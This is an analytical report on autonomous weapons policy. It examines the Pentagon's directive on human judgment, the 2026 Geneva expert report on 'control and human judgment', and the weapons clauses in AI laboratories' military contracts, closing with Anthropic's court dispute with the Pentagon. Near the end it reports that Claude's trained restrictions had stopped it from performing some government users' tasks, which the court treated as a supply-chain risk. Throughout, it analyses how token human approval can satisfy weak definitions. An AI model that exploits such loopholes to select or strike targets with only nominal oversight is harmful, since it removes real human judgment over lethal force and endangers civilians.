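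The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting the operator to them, prioritizing the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the missile in. An officer who sees a column of twelve military vehicles can select the whole column and let the missiles be allocated among the vehicles automatically, without looking at each one. The weapon is still semi-autonomous if two of the vehicles turn out to be ambulances, though the attack may be unlawful.

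Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability. The classification depends on the operator's tactics and intention, although the seeker works the same way regardless. If the selected targets move away while the missile is in flight, it may lock on to whatever has taken their place.

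The 2023 text changed the definition of "target selection" from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision, to the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds like something software does. This could make the rule stricter or looser. If the software identified the target and an officer merely agreed, one could argue that the software selected it and that the weapon is autonomous despite the officer's click. A manufacturer would answer that the target became a target "for engagement" only when the officer clicked. The revision also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in these definitions. This has no obvious legal effect because the glossary still defines an operator as a person, but the rule that a human must select the target now depends on that glossary entry.

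A token approval can satisfy either version. Suppose software proposes two hundred buildings across a city and an officer signs the list. The buildings are hardly a formation, but the signature can count as two hundred individual selections. The directive doesn't require the officer to open the files, and it sets no limit on the time between her signature and the strikes. The weapons that then strike the buildings count as semi-autonomous, and no senior official has to review them. One argument against this reading is the directive's proviso that operator control must be "retained over the decision to select" targets. Someone who has four seconds per nomination arguably doesn't control that decision. But the directive doesn't define control either, and the Pentagon would decide whether its own practice complied.

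The 2012 text was stricter about lost communications links. It explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed, they would not begin attacking targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 revision dropped this requirement. The outcome is similar on paper, because a drone designed to attack such targets after losing its link should still need senior review. The exemption from that review now covers only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.

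### The January 2026 memo

Human Rights Watch's claim that a January 2026 memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement goes further than the memo's published text. The memo is a six-page AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. It does not mention Directive 3000.09 or use the phrase "human judgment", so it repeals nothing expressly, though its classified annex could contain more. Later documents also treat the directive as being in force. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision, and in June the president ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would make little sense if the memo had already repealed it.

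The worry behind the claim is better founded. The memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it without the urgent need or the Deputy Secretary's signature required for a waiver under the directive itself. Nothing public shows that the board has done so. The memo also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", although "appropriate" gets much of its meaning from testing. It requires officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The department's chief digital and AI officer must align all existing AI guidance with these priorities, and contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

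### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum doesn't single out the definitions, but CSIS and Tan both argued afterwards for updating them.

The president's memorandum requires the new version to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Human judgment isn't among the stated aims, and "human oversight" appears only in a criticism of America's competitors for caring little about it. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that attacks by itself while somebody watches could meet that definition, and perhaps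 so could one whose mistakes somebody corrects only after the first strike.

In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he wanted Congress to put human decisions about force into law. His reassurance covers reliability better than judgment, because commanders have a strong reason to reject weapons that miss but much less reason to reject an approval process that is too quick.

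It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, but no reissued directive seems to have become public by early December. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new drone command without mentioning a reissued directive, although this is weak evidence because the article is about a different project. Until a new text appears, the 2023 wording is the best guide to the policy.

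### What the Senate committee proposed

A statute would be harder to change than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording is stronger than the directive's "designed to allow" because it concerns what people do. The draft would also put the existing review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

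The draft doesn't define "appropriate" either, but it adds concrete requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must also keep records of its target selection data and logic. Those records could help expose token approval if they also showed what the approver saw and when. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

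The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its own version of the bill in the same month. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the leaders of both committees in October, so the text was probably still open then. In early December, it was not publicly clear whether the Senate committee's language on human judgment had survived the negotiations.

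## What did the Geneva talks agree about human control, and what did they leave open?

The United States kept its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", while diplomats in Geneva sought one that most governments could share. After three years of drafting, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report on 4 September 2026 that requires "control and human judgment" over lethal autonomous weapons. States agreed that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people only tell it what kind of target to attack. They did not agree on how much control is enough, when people must exercise it, or whether the requirement adds anything to existing law.

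### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a memorandum for delegates that November, the group listed three elements:

- Information: the people who plan and carry out an attack know enough about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for proposing this particular object as a target.
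- Action: an operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A token approver meets the second requirement, because a click is a positive step, and arguably the third, because her name is in the log. But she doesn't meet the first if she never learned why the software chose the building. The word "meaningful" also implies that some human involvement is too slight to count, but it doesn't set a minimum.

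Campaigners still use the phrase. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that meaningful responsibility and accountability depend on it, though by then the official draft had different wording. UNODA (2026) lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The new wording came in the rolling text, a draft that the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. By December 2025 it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" resembles both the American "appropriate" and the "context-appropriate human involvement" that Britain had adopted in 2022. It suits governments that, reasonably, want the level of human attention to vary with the weapon. But it gives up the minimum that "meaningful" implied, since a government can always argue that its own context requires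 very little. Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

The last change came in the final week of the talks, when the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate explained the appeal of this wording in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial record made by speech recognition. Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" because that phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, and the planning and activation of a mission.

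Britain supported the change for a different reason. Its delegate argued that states control their armed forces and equipment in many ways, and that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls that compliance with the law may require. A software boundary that stops a drone from leaving a valley would presumably be another. It would limit the harm the drone could do, but it wouldn't prevent a strike on a target building in the valley after a family had moved in.

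Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one. Greece accepted it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Canada accepted it on condition that the paragraph still described people's role in determining how much control was necessary. The supporters of human control gave up the adjective "human" before "control" and relied on the rest of the paragraph to convey that meaning. Human Rights Watch had asked for the adjective to cover both words.

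### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons that the rest of the report applies to. The table compares that paragraph with the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS).

| Element | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Weapons and technology in a "functionally integrated" combination | Weapons and technology "operating together" |
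| Test | The system "can" identify, select and engage a target | The system "is capable of" doing so |
| Death | Absent from the main sentence | The system can engage a target in a way that kills |
| Human role | No operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| Targets set in advance | A system stays in the class even if a person sets target parameters | A system stays in if people set only a class of targets, but leaves if they determine the specific target or group |

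The chair explained the test shortly before the report's adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of the last afternoon. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that it doesn't matter what a system was designed for or what its primary function is. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone out of the class by calling its autonomous mode a backup.

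Defining the class by what a weapon is capable of helps against token approval. If a technician can switch off a drone's confirm button in the settings, the drone is capable of attacking without human intervention, even if an officer clicks the button every time. The button takes the drone out of the class only if the drone can't attack without it, or if the officer's click counts as determining the specific target.

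Britain's delegation proposed keeping the word "can", according to the United Nations transcript of the debate on paragraph 25, although its government had objected in 2024 to definitions based on capability. The government may have found the word easier to accept in a description that creates no ban. Israel preferred to describe components that operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target, which is closer to a test of purpose.

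States also argued about whether a weapon had to be lethal to be included. The chair had suggested adding "with lethal force", which Greece supported. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones, and Denmark pointed out that the law on weapons has no lethality requirement. The adopted wording mentions loss of life, but a separate clause addresses non-lethal uses. The chair explained that any system with the described capability is included. A drone that can kill a tank's crew is therefore still included even if its operators send it only against empty vehicles.

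The phrase "operating together" is harder to pin down. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under the earlier wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a program elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. The parts change from one attack to the next, and Sari concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

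Read literally, the paragraph could cover components just because they could contribute to an attack. An AI model that sorts drone footage might be covered if its output can reach an autonomous weapon. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons (the campaign group is named after this article). Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the states intended it.

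The chair told delegates that "operate together" meant the same as the earlier wording on functional integration. Sari doubts this, and the debate supports him. Israel welcomed the new phrase because it eased concerns about the "potentially broad scope" of functional integration, while South Africa welcomed it because it covered functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems. Both governments could accept the phrase because they expected it to have different effects. Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success and expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations.

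The wording on human intervention also changed. The test in the December draft was whether an operator intervened in identifying, selecting and engaging the target. The adopted phrase no longer ties the intervention to those tasks, so a lawyer might argue that an operator who steers a drone to the right valley has intervened, even though the drone then picks its own targets. The rule on preset targets makes that argument hard to defend, but the main sentence sets no minimum for what an intervention must involve. Panama's 2024 complaint about the loss of "nominal human input" therefore still applies.

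### A class of targets or a specific group

The adopted version keeps the substance of the December rule on preset target parameters but adds an exception. A system is not a lethal autonomous weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

The exception is sensible because without it the description might include a missile that homes in on the one ship its crew selected. But a loose reading of "group", like the one the Pentagon's 2012 directive left open, could leave the rule with no effect.

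The chair recorded an understanding meant to prevent this. A specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception doesn't apply if the system decides which objects within a category or class to attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes a very similar distinction, which is also useful for drafting rules on what a single approval may cover.

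Norway had given a narrower reading three days earlier, when the draft still said "individual group". Its delegate thought the members of a group must share a place and time, like a convoy moving down a particular road. If an operator named three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, they would not form a group, and the weapon sent after them would still count as autonomous. Israel's delegate, by contrast, maintained that once people have determined "the specific target or specific targets", a human has already made the critical judgment.

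The two readings give different answers for the officer who signs a list of two hundred buildings across a city. On Norway's reading, the list is not a group, so her signature doesn't take the weapon out of the class. On Israel's, it probably does, because the list contains specific targets. One could also argue from the chair's word "themselves" that she never determined anything, since software compiled the list and she only accepted it. But the record doesn't settle the case, because "themselves" comes from an oral explanation and the chair's example was a formation.

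Delegates also disagreed about timing. The chair had suggested that the exception apply only if people determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the important question was who chose the target. China pointed out that armies have used weapons triggered by their targets since the First World War, and nobody can know in advance when a target will trigger one. Britain proposed the "circumstances" of the engagement instead, and the United States proposed the "timing" of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future attack, only take the expected ones into account.

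These objections to an exact moment are fair, but the concern behind the proposal is serious because a target chosen on Monday may no longer be lawful on Thursday. The chair's final explanation of "specific group" covers who made the choice but not how long before the attack they made it.

### What the report asks people to control

The chair summarised the provisions on control a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and sets out relevant measures. The July draft had put the measures in paragraph 36, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its main components:

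- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Limits apply to the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters.
- Somebody can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

During the final week, the chair's revision dropped the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. Türkiye's delegate commented on a provision on mission parameters, paragraph 36(d), on the last afternoon, so it was still in the text then.

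These measures mostly restrict the weapon and its mission. They would prevent a commander from releasing a drone over a province for a month to attack whatever looks military. They do much less about a person who approves one target nomination after another. An officer with four seconds per target may still have a proper chain of command, a small area of operation and an off switch. The December draft came closest to addressing her situation in its requests that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and that interfaces be understandable.

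Her approval may also keep the additional measures in paragraph 36 from applying at all. That paragraph covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and if her click counts as determining the specific target, the weapon is no longer one under paragraph 25. The general law of armed conflict would still govern the attack.

Bangladesh's delegate warned of something close to this danger. The revised draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and he said human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". He also wanted people to judge each attack by its expected effects and circumstances instead of making a general legal assessment. Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted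 the idea of autonomy.

The ICRC took a middle position that answers part of Singapore's objection. Its delegate argued that the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A crew can control the effects of an automatic gun by switching it on only when no civilian aircraft are near. This approach helps less with a strike on a house, where the effects depend on who is inside at the time.

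Even governments that accepted the measures disagreed about their force. The ICRC described them as a minimum baseline, all required for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying. It noted that they were already general and set no maximum area or duration for a mission. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose among them according to context. Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state.

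Türkiye's delegate denied that the references to control and judgment create a new standard, and went further by stating that "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this view it has fewer obligations than many other countries. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier, and it rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data.

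The ICRC also says that control over effects comes from existing law and is not a new standard. It concludes that the measures are compulsory because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Türkiye concludes that the report adds nothing to what each state has accepted. Both can endorse the same paragraph, and a customer and an AI laboratory that copied it into a contract could disagree in the same way.

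### What the final week removed

The original draft did more to help people check a machine's choices, because it required lethal autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations transcript of a later debate, Britain described "traceable" as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. An investigator would need such a record to find out why software had proposed a school as a target, and whether the approver could have noticed the mistake.

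Some delegations asked how predictable or explainable a weapon had to be. Australia suggested adding a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore agreed. Britain thought "explainable" could replace "traceable". Ukraine, which had more recent experience of drone warfare than most of the governments present, called the predictability and reliability requirements "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want both.

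The final version dropped the references to all four qualities. It also leaves out ethical considerations and the references to design and development, and it covers only international humanitarian law, not human rights law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The deletion of "design and development" matters most to companies that build AI models, since that is much of what they do. Legal review of new weapons remained, as paragraph 37.

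Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had both urged states to keep the draft largely intact and use it as the basis for a treaty, though both wanted additions. The ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggled to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. For example, software may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch wanted the same ban but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

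The ICRC's other proposal, which earlier versions of the rolling text had included, would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it becomes protected again once they get off. A tank changes status much less often, so a tank chosen as a target hours before a strike is more likely to still be lawful when the strike happens. The restriction would also have limited the damage from token approval, because approvers who check little do the most harm where a target's status can change quickly.

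### The Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its work and decide the next steps. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. In November, an AFP report published by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put support for legally binding rules at around 100 countries. Neither level of support was enough to secure a decision, because the convention works by consensus.

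Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel as resisting binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts.

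Løvold describes how the proposed mandate shrank over the last two days. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, brackets surrounded its main provisions, with "instrument" offered as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, negotiators tried a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, that phrase was gone, and states would merely "elaborate" an instrument.

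The final decision leaves open whether future rules will be binding, but a diplomat quoted by AFP saw some value in it because a protocol "remains a possibility". The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador had warned on the last day that leaving without any deal would be terrible. The experts have until 2028 to report back.

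The United States and China also discussed military AI directly that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Neither government has published a definition of "involved", which could describe a commander who spends a week planning an attack or an officer who clicks through a queue of approvals.

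## What do AI laboratories' policies and contracts say about autonomous weapons?

Governments haven't settled what these terms mean, so a laboratory that wants to limit military use must write its own threshold or adopt one from its customer. Anthropic wrote its own, while OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon takes its standard from the law and Pentagon policy. Google's contract relies on the word "appropriate". Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted any use that the Pentagon considers lawful.

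Much of the wording of these policies and contracts is secret. Anthropic publishes its general policy but not its Pentagon contract. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract. Journalists have reported a few phrases from Google's contract, and no text from xAI's seems to be public.

### Anthropic's general ban and its military exception

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids customers from developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". This rule has no autonomy threshold. It forbids both software that only proposes targets to an officer and software that fires by itself, so adding a confirm button does not make such software permissible. A separate rule against tracking people without their consent gives "battlefield management" as an example of a forbidden use.

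But the policy also lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission, if the contract and its safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The Pentagon had such a contract. It prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling in the company's dispute with the department.

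Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the clearest public account of the company's weapons restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and both choose and attack targets automatically. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He objected that today's models are not reliable enough for full autonomy and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet, but he didn't rule it out forever. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

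The word "entirely" makes this definition much narrower. Read literally, it permits a gun that picks its targets and fires while a sailor watches, and a system whose targets an officer approves in a few seconds each, because neither takes humans out of the loop entirely. The contract may define its terms better than this short public statement does.

Amodei's reason for the restriction is a stronger argument against token approval than his definition is. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, it will make the same mistakes when an officer approves its choices without reading them. On that reasoning, the restriction should depend on whether the human check catches errors, but the definition depends only on whether a human is in the loop.

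Anthropic has written a stricter standard for civilian decisions. When a customer uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or ending a tenancy, Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation and the authority to change it. The policy doesn't define "meaningfully" or set a minimum review time, but a reviewer who approves a recommendation without reading it would clearly fail the standard. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic's military contract had a similar requirement for strikes.

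The same policy uses weaker wording for machines. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for when Claude autonomously takes physical actions, such as steering a vehicle or moving an industrial arm. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and limits such as those on speed and force must not depend on the model. These controls apply only when hardware acts on Claude's output "without human approval", so a customer could argue that they don't apply if someone clicks to approve each movement. A separate exemption is better drafted because it covers commands that a qualified person "reviews" before the equipment carries them out.

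### OpenAI's red line and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states a public red line and quotes an extract from the contract that differs from it. The red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the contract, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

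A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve arguably doesn't direct anything "independently", even if the officer barely reads the proposals. The second qualification matters more, since the ban applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve individual attacks. If a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself has passed the directive's senior review, the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that no policy requires human control over it, so the clause doesn't forbid its use. OpenAI could reply that the law of armed conflict requires people to control a weapon's effects, as the ICRC maintains, but the Pentagon needn't accept that reading.

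The clause also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". The standard again depends on rules set by others, and the clause doesn't specify what an approval must involve.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears wrong, given the published wording and long-standing American contract law. The wording supports them on human control, because the sentence about it mentions "Department policy" without a date. The directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears in a separate sentence about testing AI before deployment. Unpublished parts of the contract might fix the date for both. This matters because the president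 has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

On 2 March, days after the announcement, OpenAI and the department added language on surveillance that expressly covers commercially bought personal data, so they could evidently write more specific terms when they wanted to. The published additions don't change the weapons clause.

OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as on the contract. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer, and the company runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep attacking after jamming cuts its link. But while the link holds, a model in a data centre could identify trucks in the drone's video and send back their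 coordinates, and much simpler onboard software could carry out the attack.

The company also promises to keep its own cleared personnel "in the loop". These are safety researchers and engineers who help the government use the system. The announcement does not give them any say over individual strikes.

### Google and xAI

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. The pledge had no autonomy threshold. Google removed it from its AI principles in February 2025.

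In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The Next Web reports that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, the system "should not be used" for autonomous weapons, which here covers "target selection" too, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

This clause could be broader than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection. Selection comes before the attack, so the clause might cover software that only draws up a target list. But it allows any of these uses under "appropriate" oversight and control, and the reported text doesn't define what counts as appropriate. "Should not" is also weaker than "will not". According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), critics argue that such commitments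 rest on contract language that isn't legally binding.

Other reported terms leave Google little power to enforce its own reading. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which credits the technology publication The Information, reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". 9to5Google notes that the company must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If Google learned that officers were approving targets in four seconds each, it could object that this wasn't appropriate oversight, but the reported terms give it no way to stop them. Google can still decline particular projects. On the day it confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had quietly dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm project.

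xAI's agreement came two months earlier. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports, on the word of a Defense official, that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was then resisting. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* puts it slightly differently, as any purpose the department "deems" lawful. The difference matters in a dispute, because under Engadget's version the department's own opinion of the law settles the matter. At least nobody could mistake these terms for a ban on autonomous weapons.

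### The clauses compared

The table describes Anthropic's military restriction in Amodei's words, since the contract itself is not public.

| Clause | What act does it forbid? | What human involvement lifts the ban? | Whose standard is it? | Can the customer change the standard alone? | Who decides whether it was met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general policy | Making or operating weapons software, including for targeting | None | Anthropic's | No, but Anthropic can agree other terms with a government | Anthropic |
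| Anthropic, military restriction | Use in fully autonomous weapons | On a literal reading, any that keeps a person in the loop | Anthropic's | No | Not public |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract | "Independently" directing autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | Whatever control those rules require | The law's and the Pentagon's | OpenAI says no; Howard and Versweyveld dispute that | Not stated; OpenAI runs its own checks and could terminate for a violation |
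| Google, Pentagon contract (as reported) | Use in autonomous weapons, including target selection | "Appropriate human oversight and control" | Undefined | It may not need to, since it can interpret "appropriate" | In practice the Pentagon, since Google has no veto |
| xAI, Pentagon agreement (as reported) | Unlawful uses only | None beyond what the law requires | The law's, perhaps as the Pentagon reads it | It can change its own policies, but not statutes or treaties | Probably the Pentagon |

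Anthropic's general policy is the only rule in the table that token approval clearly cannot satisfy, because it bans targeting even when a human approves it. That ban would not suit a customer whose officers want help with targeting and intend to check the results properly. None of the published or reported military wording limits how many targets one approval may cover or specifies what the approver must see.

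### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's most sensitive classified systems. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael later cited an executive's questions about an overseas operation as a reason to doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

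Later in January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. By his account, the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

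On 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, which goes much further than declining to buy from a company whose terms it rejects.

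The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal court in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude at the end of April.

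Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Lin set aside the designation made under the narrower statute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), says the ruling found unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these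 had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company advocated AI regulation. It also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute, so it saw no conflict between the two results.

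Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law's list of acts, which includes "sabotage", as referring to deliberate subversion and deception, and thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

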